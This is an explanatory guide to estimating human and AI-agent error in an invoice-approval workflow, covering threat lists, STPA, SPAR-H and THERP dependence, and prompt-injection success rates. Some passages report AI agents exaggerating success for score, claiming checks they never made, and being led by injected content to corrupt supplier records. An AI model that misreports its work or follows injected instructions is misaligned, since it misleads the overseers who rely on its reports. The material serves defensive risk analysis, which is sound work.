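Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* proposes extending SHERPA to work shared between people and AI. It is practitioners' guidance from a consultancy that offers such analyses, and it reports no trial of the extended method. Its author, Dominic Furniss, recommends first studying how people actually do the work. In a project on intensive care, he and a colleague learned that nurses sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. Hospital rules forbade this, but experienced nurses thought that, for some drugs, it was less risky than waiting. They did not want to tell managers because they expected them to tighten the rules.

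The invoice clerk may have a similar workaround. If a supplier never answers its recorded number, she may have started calling the number at the bottom of its latest email. An analyst who reads only the written procedure will miss this, even though it defeats the check. The clerk will probably mention it only if she does not expect to be punished.

The next step in the proposal is to map which tasks belong to people, which belong to the AI, and where information passes between them. The analyst then looks for three groups of failures:

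- The AI itself may fail, for example by inventing information or miscalculating.
- The interaction may fail, as when people trust a wrong recommendation, lose skills through lack of practice or bypass a safeguard.
- The design may fail, for instance by giving people a monitoring task that nobody could do well.

For the clerk, these groups add three things that can go wrong. The agent's summary may contain an invented statement, the clerk may only skim the original email because the summary is usually right, and the queue may be too long for the clerk to make all the required calls.

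### Threat lists for AI agents

Several organisations and researchers have compiled threats specific to AI agents. The best known list, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), has fifteen risks and is practitioners' guidance for software developers. The risks include false entries in an agent's memory, errors that build up as it reasons, misuse of its privileges and unsafe use of its tools. Eslami and Yu (2025) apply the list to cars in a research paper, *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*. They summarise the risks as arising because agents keep memories, reason in several steps, pursue changing objectives and communicate with one another.

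OWASP also has a guide for systems with several agents. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 further threat classes based on research in multi-agent security. They judge that the guide omits ten of these and covers the other seven only in part. They selected the classes to fill gaps in the guide, so these figures do not measure how complete it is.

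Several of the proposed classes cover failures that occur when one agent checks another's work, and they apply easily to a human checker. An agent's confident tone may persuade the checker to approve a faulty result. An agent may exaggerate its success, without any outside attacker, because doing so improves its score. A checker may start accepting everything because the system rewards completed tasks. The clerk faces all three if the agent writes "details confirmed" in its summary and the manager judges both of them by the length of the queue. Another class covers security filters that lose part of a message's meaning when they rewrite it. In the invoice firm, such a filter might shorten "an email claims that the supplier has changed banks" to "the supplier has changed banks".

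Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, presents MAESTRO, which is also practitioners' guidance. It divides a system into seven layers:

1. The underlying AI model.
2. The data the agents use.
3. The software frameworks for building agents.
4. The infrastructure they run on.
5. Evaluation and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance.
7. The wider ecosystem of agents, applications and users.

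The analyst breaks the system down into these layers, lists threats within each layer and then across layers, estimates the risks, plans countermeasures and keeps monitoring. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to corrupt the agent's data, which corrupts the next version of the model.

Huang considers STRIDE a reasonable start but too narrow for agents, because it has no explicit place for attacks on machine learning, unpredictable autonomous behaviour or interactions between agents. MAESTRO also has a gap concerning the clerk. For systems in which people work alongside an agent, Huang's example is an attacker who manipulates people's feedback so that the agent learns the wrong behaviour. The invoice firm's more pressing problem is that a deceived agent may mislead the clerk who relies on it.

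Some listed threats also have much less experimental evidence than others. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and examined 22 that tested attacks and released their materials, along with 11 benchmarks. Most of the tests attacked a single agent through its prompts, memory or tools. Threats involving people and agents together received less attention. The researchers warn that their selection does not represent all research, but a firm should not assume that anyone has tested a threat just because it appears on a well-known list.

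### The clerk's decision in one table

The rows of the table are the four STPA situations, and the columns are the three causes of deviation. "Given when harmful" has two rows because a false request and a wrong digit need different remedies. The entries are examples.

| Unsafe action by the clerk | Error | Influence | Own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not approve a genuine change | Overlooks the request in a long queue | Believes a caller who poses as the supplier and withdraws the request | Delays payment to a rival of the supplier she secretly owns |
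| Approves a change the supplier did not request | Clicks on the wrong request | Dials a number that a fraudster has put in the record | Approves an accomplice's request without calling |
| Approves a genuine change with the wrong account number | Mishears or mistypes a digit | Copies the number from a forged "correction" that arrives after the call | Enters her own account number |
| Approves before the call, or after the payment has left | Believes a colleague has made the call | Obeys someone posing as the manager, who says the call can wait | Skips the call to leave early and records it as made |
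| Lifts a hold too soon, or keeps it too long | Forgets the hold after the supplier has confirmed | Gives in to a caller who threatens to stop deliveries | Keeps the hold until the supplier offers her a gift |

Bribery belongs under "own aim" because a bribed clerk wants the false change to go through. A clerk who is threatened into making the change does not want it to, so threats belong under "influence".

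An analyst who used only STRIDE would look for an attacker. They would find most of the middle column and, if they remembered that the clerk might be the attacker, much of the right-hand one. They would probably miss the five honest errors, even though a mistyped digit can send a supplier's money to a stranger just as fraud can.

SHERPA would fill in the error column and describe the outward form of some other entries. For example, it would classify a skipped call as an omitted check, whatever the reason. But because the method does not cover intent, the analyst may choose a remedy such as an on-screen reminder, which would help the clerk who thought her colleague had called but do nothing about the clerk who records calls she never made. A log from the telephone system would expose the false records. The proposed extension of SHERPA to AI mentions people who deliberately fool a face-recognition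 system, but none of its three groups covers an employee who wants the wrong outcome.

STPA gives the analyst the rows but leaves the causes open, so a well-meaning team may list only honest mistakes. The columns are meant to prevent this, and they also show where one remedy is not enough. For instance, reading back the account number catches a misheard digit, but a clerk who deliberately enters her own account number can still read back the correct one.

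### Attacks that run through several decisions

The table covers one decision, but an attack may involve several. "Dials a number that a fraudster has put in the record" is the last step of the two-email attack described earlier. A team that ranks each decision separately would probably put phone number updates near the bottom, because they move no money.

Carlucci and colleagues reject failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each component might fail, for a similar reason. FMEA suits failures of individual parts better than dangers that come from how the parts interact. Eslami and Yu describe such a danger in cars where one agent interprets the user's wishes and another proposes manoeuvres. A small distortion in what the first agent has stored about the user can lead to unsafe behaviour after it passes to the second.

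Baek and colleagues try to keep such connections visible by labelling each threat with the parts it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates and the types of system in which researchers have tested it. The telephone-number attack would affect the agent and the supplier record, cross from the mailbox to the agent and from the agent to the clerk, and violate the integrity of the record. But these labels do not show the order of events, which the attack depends on, so the analyst has to write it down. For each entry in the table, it helps to note which earlier action would make it possible and which later action it would allow.

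Gradual change is harder to record in this way. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), one of the three methods that Carlucci and colleagues used, examines how everyday variations in work can combine into a dangerous state without any distinct failure. After a year without fraud, the clerk's calls may become shorter and the manager's deadlines tighter, but no single day's work would look wrong enough to list in the table.

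### What is known about coverage

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and recommends using it to complement AI companies' existing methods or check their coverage. His evidence is a demonstration based on a published safety argument about an AI agent that might leak a company's code. He used a list of 18 hazards and concentrated on one. From the resulting unsafe control actions, he chose four for closer study, without claiming that they were the most important. The demonstration shows that STPA can identify relevant causes for such a system, but measuring coverage would require another team to analyse the same scenario by another method.

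He also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Fixing these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, according to the study. This is encouraging for a modest effort, but the estimate is a judgement about what would have happened, and the study does not show whether a simpler method would have found the same defects.

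Carlucci and colleagues compared methods more directly by applying three of them to one scenario, an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company. The early-concept method related to STPA produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published rules. For example, the rules named a party that could expand the use of an AI system before an audit, but none that could reduce it. STPA highlighted delays that made otherwise correct interventions ineffective, and FRAM highlighted the slow weakening of safeguards. The findings complemented each other, but the comparison did not measure how many of the real dangers the three methods together found. None of these studies applied STRIDE, STPA and SHERPA to the same system, so the choice between these methods depends mostly on the kinds of deviation each can describe.

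Filling in tables for every decision takes a lot of work, and Mylius suggests that language models could do more of it if the method is systematic. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA's four questions to a tool of this kind and to the people and software that check its output. The hazards it identifies include a report that goes out before anyone has resolved the errors found in it, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If the invoice firm uses a language model to list its threats, it should first find out who can edit the documents the model will read, and it should exclude the supplier mailbox from those documents.

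## Estimating how often people err

The table of unsafe approvals gives equal space to a mistyped digit and a click on the wrong request. To decide which to deal with first, the firm needs some idea of how often each will happen. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a way to estimate this for honest mistakes. It usually produces a human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task when called on to do it.

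In most methods, according to Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design*, the analyst identifies possible errors, models how they combine with equipment failures, and then estimates their probabilities. The estimate normally starts with a default probability, which the analyst multiplies by performance shaping factors that represent conditions such as time pressure or a poor display. A factor above 1 raises the estimated probability of an error, and a factor below 1 lowers it. The number of factors ranges from three to 50, depending on the method.

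### Defining the failure

"The clerk makes a mistake" is too vague to have a probability. A usable definition states the task, the failure and the occasions on which she can fail, such as "the clerk approves a payment when the account number shown in the agent's summary differs from the one in the supplier's record".

A human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Suppose 10 of the firm's 1,000 monthly payments have a wrong account number, and the clerk approves one of them. Her HEP is 0.1. An analyst who divided her one mistake by all 1,000 payments would get 0.001, underestimating her HEP by a factor of 100. The number of wrong payments that reach her needs a separate estimate, because it depends on suppliers, fraudsters and the agent.

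Her human error probability (HEP) does not cover losses that occur even though she follows her role specification, for example when the summary wrongly shows two matching numbers.

### A base probability and its conditions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) in 2005 as a simplified method for analysts who have little time. It estimates the probability of errors that analysts have already identified by other means, starting from 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking in a task, including a simple decision to act, while an "action" is something like pressing a button. People rarely act without thinking, so *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out.

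SPAR-H has eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each has a neutral value of 1. The analyst should change that value only with enough information to judge the factor and good reason to think that the factor strongly affects the task at hand.

The clerk's main difficulty on an ordinary day is her screen. The summary shows the invoice's account number at the top and the recorded number two pages further down. Whaley and colleagues mention a similar problem in nuclear plants, where investigators found that operators had trouble monitoring readings that were not all in one place. SPAR-H multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 10 for a poor display:

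0.01 × 10 = 0.1

She may also click "approve" when she means "hold", but this adds only 0.001 to the probability of error, so the analyst can ignore it here. A confirmation box reading "are you sure?" would address the smaller source of error.

At the end of the month, conditions are worse. The clerk has exactly as much time as her checks require, which SPAR-H calls "barely adequate" and gives a factor of 10. If she is also under high stress, the analyst applies a factor of 2. The three factors multiply to 10 × 10 × 2 = 200, and the base probability of 0.01 becomes 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction formula, where *N* is the base probability and *F* the product of the factors:

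HEP = *N* × *F* / (*N* × (*F* − 1) + 1)

For the clerk, this gives

0.01 × 200 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67

The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, because odds have no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 1. An error probability of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 200 gives 200 to 99, or about two errors for every success, which is a probability of 0.67.

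Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the uncorrected result would exceed 1. This creates an oddity, which is visible in the table because it also lists the formula's result for every row.

| Conditions | Product of factors | Base × product | With the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Poor display | 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Poor display, barely adequate time | 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
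| Poor display, barely adequate time, high stress | 200 | 2 | 0.67 |

With a poor display and barely adequate time, the uncorrected result is exactly 1, so the rule, read literally, makes failure certain. Adding high stress triggers the correction, which lowers the estimate to 0.67 even though stress doesn't help the clerk. Analysts comparing such conditions can avoid this problem by using the correction formula throughout.

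The factor for stress is also open to question. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice, and a shortage of time often causes stress. If the deadline is the only reason the clerk is tense, the analyst should count it under available time and leave stress at 1. They also advise treating stress as neutral in situations that people expect, even if they feel some anxiety, and the clerk would expect the end of the month. The factor of 2 would be easier to defend if, for example, a major supplier had unexpectedly threatened to stop deliveries that afternoon. Leaving stress at 1 lowers the estimated probability of failure from about 0.67 to 0.50.

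### When one check depends on another

If the clerk and the manager each miss 1 wrong payment in 10, they will both miss 1 in 100 (0.1 × 0.1) only if the manager is no more likely to miss a payment when the clerk has missed it. HRA analysts call the connection between such failures dependence, and most HRA methods handle it with an approach taken from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

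According to Boring, THERP was the first systematic method of identifying, modelling and quantifying human errors. Swain and Guttmann (1980) circulated a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for use and comment, and the final version followed in 1983. The method divides work into small steps, such as turning a switch, and has five levels of dependence between one step and the next. In the formulas below, *N* is the probability that the second person would fail alone. The last two columns assume that the clerk and the manager would each have a 0.1 probability of a miss when working alone.

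| Dependence | Chance of a second failure after the first | For the manager | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If two checks each miss 10 wrong payments in 100, both miss 1 in 100 when the checks are independent and 5.5 in 100 under high dependence. In the formulas, when the first check fails, the second fails automatically in a fixed share of cases and otherwise works as well as it would alone. That share is 1 in 20 for low dependence, 1 in 7 for moderate and 1 in 2 for high.

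Under high dependence, making the manager more careful therefore helps very little. If his probability of missing an error when working independently fell from 0.1 to 0.01, his chance of missing what the clerk missed would fall only from 0.55 to 0.505. Making his check independent would reduce that chance to 0.1, even if he were no more careful.

These shares are less exact than they look, because they have no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but later methods have kept the formulas unchanged. The shares are best understood as a way to make analysts consider how much one check relies on another.

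### Choosing the level of dependence

Small steps in a single task usually depend on each other, so THERP requires the analyst to justify treating them as independent. SPAR-H applies the same five levels of dependence to larger pieces of work, for which Whaley and colleagues require the analyst to justify assuming any dependence. They attribute dependence to a misunderstanding of the situation that persists from one piece of work to the next. The same person may hold it throughout, or two people may share it because they rely on the same readings. Information that corrects the misunderstanding removes the dependence.

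To judge whether errors in two tasks are dependent, the analyst considers whether the same people are involved, how close the tasks are in time and place, and whether new information arrives between them. None of these factors is enough to establish dependence. For example, a clerk can misread one invoice on Monday and another on Tuesday for unrelated reasons.

In the invoice firm, there is a good case for high dependence between the clerk's check and the manager's. The manager reads the same poorly laid out summary as the clerk, with her approval attached. If he knows that she is careful, he may check less than he would have without that approval. SPAR-H has a rule that raises the level of dependence when a series of people check the same work, but it does not apply here because Whaley and colleagues limit it to checkers who stand over the first person's shoulder to try to recover from an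 error.

Asking a third person to check the payment using the same summary would probably add little. The firm could instead show the manager the original invoice beside the supplier record and hide the clerk's decision until he has made his own. He might then notice a difference that the summary's layout obscures.

Shared conditions are a separate reason for joint failures. At the end of the month, the manager may be as hurried as the clerk, so the analyst should adjust both error probabilities before accounting for dependence. Suppose each would then miss a wrong payment with probability 0.67. If their errors were independent, both would miss it with probability 0.45. High dependence would raise this to about 0.56, so more than half of wrong payments would pass both checks.

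The NRC has since developed a dependence model in which the analyst works out how failure at the first task changes the conditions for the next, and which kinds of mental error those changes make more likely. For the manager, the clerk's approval would count as misleading information. This takes longer than choosing one of five levels, but it shows the firm what to change.

Adhikari and colleagues describe how human checks at Société Générale failed to detect a trader's dubious investments, and the bank lost about €4.9 billion. They also warn that people may put too much trust in the combined effect of several safety barriers.

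### Placing the errors in an event tree

An event tree starts with something that has gone wrong and follows what could happen next, from left to right. Each branch has a probability, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path. For a large payment with a wrong account number on an ordinary day, there are three paths:

1. The clerk notices and holds it: 0.9.
2. The clerk misses it and the manager notices: 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045.
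3. The clerk misses it and so does the manager: 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055.

The probabilities add up to 1, as they should. If 20 such payments reach the clerk in a year (another illustrative figure), the firm should expect to send about 1.1 of them. If it had assumed independence, it would have expected to send 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

A smaller payment has only two paths because the manager never sees it, and the chance of sending it is 0.1. Under high dependence, the manager's signature stops a little under half of what the clerk misses. The firm can weigh that against his time when deciding whether to lower the limit above which he countersigns.

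The tree can also include equipment. If the payment interface is designed to reject account numbers missing from the supplier record, the firm adds a branch for whether that control works. A fault tree runs the other way, from the loss back to its causes. Boring's example joins a hardware failure and a human error with an "or", so either one alone is enough to make the system fail.

### Separating the ways a person can fail

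SPAR-H uses a single figure for diagnosis, so it does not distinguish a clerk who overlooks the difference between two account numbers from one who sees it but feels unable to hold the payment. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, distinguishes the two. The NRC developed it because analysts had begun applying HRA to situations the older methods did not cover.

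IDHEAS-ECA divides a task into five mental and practical functions, and each can fail. The clerk might fail as follows:

- *Detection:* she does not notice the two account numbers.
- *Understanding:* she notices that they differ but assumes the supplier has two accounts.
- *Decision-making:* she suspects a mistake but decides not to delay the payment.
- *Action execution:* she decides to hold the payment and clicks "approve" by accident.
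- *Interteam coordination:* the purchasing department knows about the mistake, but nobody tells her.

The method has 20 factors. Three set the base probabilities: how familiar the situation is, how reliable and available the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17, such as training, staffing, interruptions and mental fatigue, adjust those probabilities.

The analyst treats time differently than in SPAR-H, estimating one probability that a function fails and another that the person runs out of time. The second probability depends on how the time available and the time required vary. Suppose the clerk has 60 minutes for a batch of payments that takes 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the time required follows a normal distribution, she will run out of time in about 16% of cases.

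Suppose the other probabilities are 0.03 for detection, 0.01 for understanding, 0.05 for decision-making and 0.001 for execution, and that no other team is involved. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the method's tables.) They add up to 0.091. To succeed, she must avoid those failures and also finish in time, so her HEP is

1 − (1 − 0.091) × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.24

Lack of time is the largest contributor to failure. Of the other failures, the most common is deciding not to hold the payment, so clearer authority to hold it would help more than a better display. The firm could not have learned this from an overall multiplier.

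The NRC drew the data for its method from nuclear simulators, experience in nuclear power and other fields, published experiments and experts' estimates. Because it remained uncertain how best to combine the factors, the NRC commissioned the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for the formula. The laboratory reviewed the literature and interviewed developers of human reliability analysis methods.

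### Comparing predictions with real crews

A human reliability analysis (HRA) method may follow good practice and still give inaccurate probabilities. To test them, researchers need to watch people perform the tasks. The International HRA Empirical Study and the later US HRA Empirical Study did this with nuclear control-room crews in simulators. Teams of analysts predicted where the crews would have difficulty and how likely they were to fail, and the researchers compared these predictions with the crews' performance. Estimates for the same event could differ tenfold or more. Some of the disagreement was between teams using the same method, so the choice of method does not fully determine the estimate.

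Even a good simulator study has trouble measuring rare failures. If 14 crews attempt a task and all succeed, the true failure probability could be as high as about 0.19 (the 95% upper confidence limit). The result cannot distinguish a task that crews fail 1 time in 10 from one they fail 1 time in 10,000. Such studies are better for testing whether analysts have correctly identified which tasks are hard.

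Versions of the same method can also disagree. The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) rates nine working conditions to judge how much control a person has over a task. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) reports that earlier researchers found large error ranges and inconsistent predictions among CREAM's three versions. The paper uses an improved version to add probabilities to formal verification. Ordinary verification can show that a human mistake might lead to a loss, but not how likely that mistake is. Adding probabilities helps designers decide which problems to fix first, as long as the probabilities are reasonable.

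In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, Levine (2025) identifies the shortage of validated models and data as a central difficulty for human reliability analysis. Levine builds three models that link working conditions to mental failures and then to errors in gathering information, making decisions and taking action. Parts of these models are compared with operating experience from German nuclear plants, and with simulator data and other methods' predictions from the US study. These comparisons are a more demanding test than asking experts whether a model looks plausible, but they cover only nuclear operators.

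### What the probabilities can support

None of these studies measured an accounts clerk. The starting value and multiplier behind the clerk's 0.1 come from a method for nuclear plants, so the firm should treat 0.1 as a rough estimate and vary it. When deciding whether to redesign the screen, the firm needs a better estimate only if its choice would change somewhere between 0.03 and 0.3. In that case, it should measure the clerk's performance before spending much money.

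Adhikari and colleagues distinguish two uses of human reliability analysis (HRA). A summative analysis estimates the overall probability of failure, for instance to help decide whether to license a plant. A formative analysis roughly ranks possible errors so that designers can improve the system. They argue that HRA is probably most useful for formative analysis, and that people who believe too strongly in the models become overconfident about the estimated risk.

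The invoice firm mostly needs the formative kind. In SPAR-H, replacing the poor display with an adequate one lowers the clerk's estimated HEP from 0.1 to 0.01. The exact size of the improvement is doubtful, but the analysis identifies a cheap change that would probably help. A claim that the firm will send 1.1 wrong payments a year would need much better evidence.

Very small results are especially suspect. Whaley and colleagues note that men aged 40 to 50 have about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per hour of dying from a heart attack, so a calculated HEP that small makes no sense unless it includes the possibility that the operator collapses. Many other unlikely events also matter at this level, and an analyst could never list them all. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.00001 for a single HEP, and expect most HEPs for responses to an accident to lie between 0.0001 and 0.1. The clerk's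 month-end result is above that range. It is a warning that she can't do the job properly under those conditions, but it isn't precise to two decimal places.

If a firm adds three checks and gives each a failure probability of 0.01, the combined risk is 1 in 1,000,000 only if the checks fail independently. They might not, because the three people doing the checks might all have received the same false information.

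### Conditions that an attacker can create

HRA normally excludes deliberate acts, so neither 0.1 nor 0.67 measures how likely the clerk is to commit fraud. An analyst who records "clerk approves a wrong payment: 0.1" in a threat model should label the figure "error only".

The deceived clerk is still trying to do her job, so another NRC method, A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), offers a useful idea for analysing influence. An analyst using ATHEANA looks for an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors that makes a particular mistake likely. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, an indicator led operators to believe that a stuck-open valve had closed. Their actions made more sense given that belief, and would have been hard to predict from an average error rate.

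The overall HEP is then an average across contexts:

HEP = sum of (probability of each context × probability of error in that context)

Suppose two of the clerk's 20 working days each month have month-end conditions. Her human error probability (HEP) is 0.67 on those days and 0.1 on the other 18, and wrong payments arrive evenly throughout the month. Her average HEP is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.67 ≈ 0.16. If a fraudster sends his invoice at the end of the month, her HEP is 0.67, so the average underestimates her chance of error on his invoice.

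He can also create similar conditions on any other day. The eight SPAR-H factors give the analyst a list of ways he might do it:

| Factor | What a fraudster could do to the clerk |
|---|---|
| Available time | Invent a payment deadline |
| Stress | Threaten to complain to her manager or stop deliveries |
| Complexity | Send several conflicting corrections to one invoice |
| Experience and training | Wait until a temporary employee replaces her |
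| Procedures | Present a case that her instructions do not cover, such as a merger of two suppliers |
| Ergonomics | Word an email so that the agent's summary obscures the important detail |
| Fitness for duty | Send the request at the end of a long day |
| Work processes | Exploit a poor handover between her and a colleague |

This use of the table extends HRA and changes what the firm should try to improve. The firm might tolerate rare bad conditions if only accidents mattered, but if a fraudster can bring them about, it needs to make them less harmful or harder to create. For example, a rule that no payment can leave on the day the request arrives would make an invented deadline much less effective.

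SPAR-H's multipliers are less useful than its list of factors, because the multipliers represent conditions that nobody designed. None of them covers a particularly convincing lie. In the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health, the click rate depended heavily on the message, so an analyst could not have used the rate for one email to measure employees' general susceptibility.

### HRA without probabilities in cyber security

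One recent approach analyses the conditions people work in without quantifying how often they err. *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure* (Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, 2026) compares how people work in three situations: normal operation, operation degraded by a cyber attack, and prolonged degraded operation. The analyst describes how workload, fatigue and other factors change between these situations and judges whether errors become more likely. The analyst then links each error to an unsafe control action, as defined in STPA, and to a design requirement.

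In one example, an operator of a safety-critical system receives many alarms at once during a suspected intrusion. Security alerts look the same as ordinary operating alarms. Under pressure, the operator misjudges the situation and responds late, so the system stays in a dangerous state for longer. The system must therefore give priority to security alerts, display them differently and force the operator to acknowledge them. The attack does part of its damage by making the operator's work harder. Analysts tend to overlook this in ordinary cyber risk assessments because they assume that people perform normally throughout.

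Thron and colleagues avoid false precision by using a ranking of "more likely" and "less likely", but a firm cannot tell from this ranking whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Their framework covers mistakes and workarounds by people who mean no harm, so it does not address a corrupt operator. It is a proof of concept with one illustrative scenario, and they leave testing in real workplaces for later.

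The invoice firm could make the same comparison of how often its clerk errs on an ordinary day, during a flood of fraudulent emails and after a week of them. By then, she may be skipping some of her telephone calls. The firm could decide in advance who will take over part of her queue and which payments can wait.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to examine requests for approval less carefully as they accumulate. It affects the clerk with her queue of payments and anyone who has to confirm each step an AI agent proposes to take on a computer. An agent that is usually right may add to the problem by encouraging people to rely on its advice.

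Whaley and colleagues note that people are bad at monitoring for long periods and that their performance typically drops after about 30 minutes. Approving payments differs somewhat from watching a gauge, because the clerk has to respond to each item. Still, if she checks her 50 daily payments in one sitting, at two minutes each, she works for 70 minutes past that point. Splitting the work into two shorter sessions, or reducing the number of items that need a person, would be more reliable than telling her to concentrate.

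Approval rates are easy to misread. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 permission requests, and a perfectly careful user would refuse 10 of them.

| User | Requests approved | Approval rate | HEP for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every harmful request | 990 | 99% | 0 |
| Misses half of the harmful requests | 995 | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

These users provide completely different levels of protection, but their approval rates are within one percentage point of each other. A high rate may mean that people have stopped reading the requests, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. To tell which, the firm has to know which requests the user should have refused. The time spent on each request is another hint, since nobody can compare two account numbers in half a second.

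Splitting one harmful action into several requests doesn't provide several independent checks. Suppose an agent needs three approvals from the same person, who would miss each harmful request 1 time in 10. If her decisions were independent, all three would get through with a probability of 0.001. Under THERP's high dependence, missing one request raises her chance of missing the next to 0.55, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.03. If she approves the whole series because the first request looked reasonable, it is 0.1. A single request that shows the complete action may protect her better than three that each show part of it.

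The most direct way to estimate the clerk's HEP is to put test payments with known faults into her queue and block them from leaving the firm. If she misses 5 out of 50, the estimate is 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.22. The firm should test on both ordinary days and month ends and estimate the HEP separately for each, because a single average would hide the difference between them. It should also avoid testing too often, since a clerk who finds a fault every morning will look harder than one who has not seen one for months.

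## Estimating how often AI agents deviate

The firm can also test its AI agent with cases whose right answers it knows. The result is a deviation rate, the share of runs in which the agent departs from its role specification, where a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The rate means little without four details:

- the model, including its version and settings
- the tools it can use and the safeguards around it
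- the task
- the attacker, if there is one, and how many attempts he gets.

Two of these details can greatly change the result. Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 also gives figures for an earlier model, Mythos 5. Without added safeguards, prompt injections succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts when it was writing code and 29.7% when it was using a web browser. The attacks also differed, so the browser may not account for the whole difference.

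Error, influence and the agent's own aims also need separate tests. An analyst can measure error by giving the agent ordinary work, but measuring influence requires someone to attack the agent. To measure how often the agent acts on its own aims, the analyst has to create situations where breaking the rules could help it do better by some standard.

### Ordinary mistakes

Suppose the firm runs the agent on 400 old invoices. On 60 of them, more than one figure could pass for the total, and the agent copies the wrong one three times. Its error rate for this task is 3 in 60, or 5%, because, as with the clerk, only the opportunities for the mistake count. (These figures are illustrative.)

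The test should compare the agent's actions with the right answer and ignore the agent's own account of what it did. Anthropic found training transcripts in which Opus 5 guessed the answer to a puzzle and then described an analysis it had not carried out. The invoice agent's statement that it compared two account numbers could also be false. A log of its tool calls would at least show whether it looked up the supplier's record.

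### Prompt injection and the number of attempts

The security company Gray Swan built a prompt injection benchmark with AI developers and with government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), many of whom work for those developers and institutes. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which its makers chose because they worked against several models. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time against its own Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have added safeguards.

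Results for older Claude models show what happens when the attacker keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6 over 200 attempts on a graphical interface. The last column of the table is calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which would be the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts if every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success.

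| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying, but their chances grow more slowly than the formula predicts, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent never gives way in half of its scenarios and gives way to 10% of attempts in the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 5% of the time on average. With a hundred attempts per scenario, an attacker succeeds at least once in about 50% of scenarios, because nearly all of the vulnerable half give way and the other half never do.

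An average over attempts hides this difference. In a test where an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario, Anthropic found almost the same success rate against Opus 5 for coding (0.56%) and for operating a computer's graphical interface (0.54%). The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while those on the graphical interface all came from 1 of 14. In that scenario, about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded, or 7.5%. A firm whose agent does only that task would far underestimate its risk if it relied on the 0.54% average.

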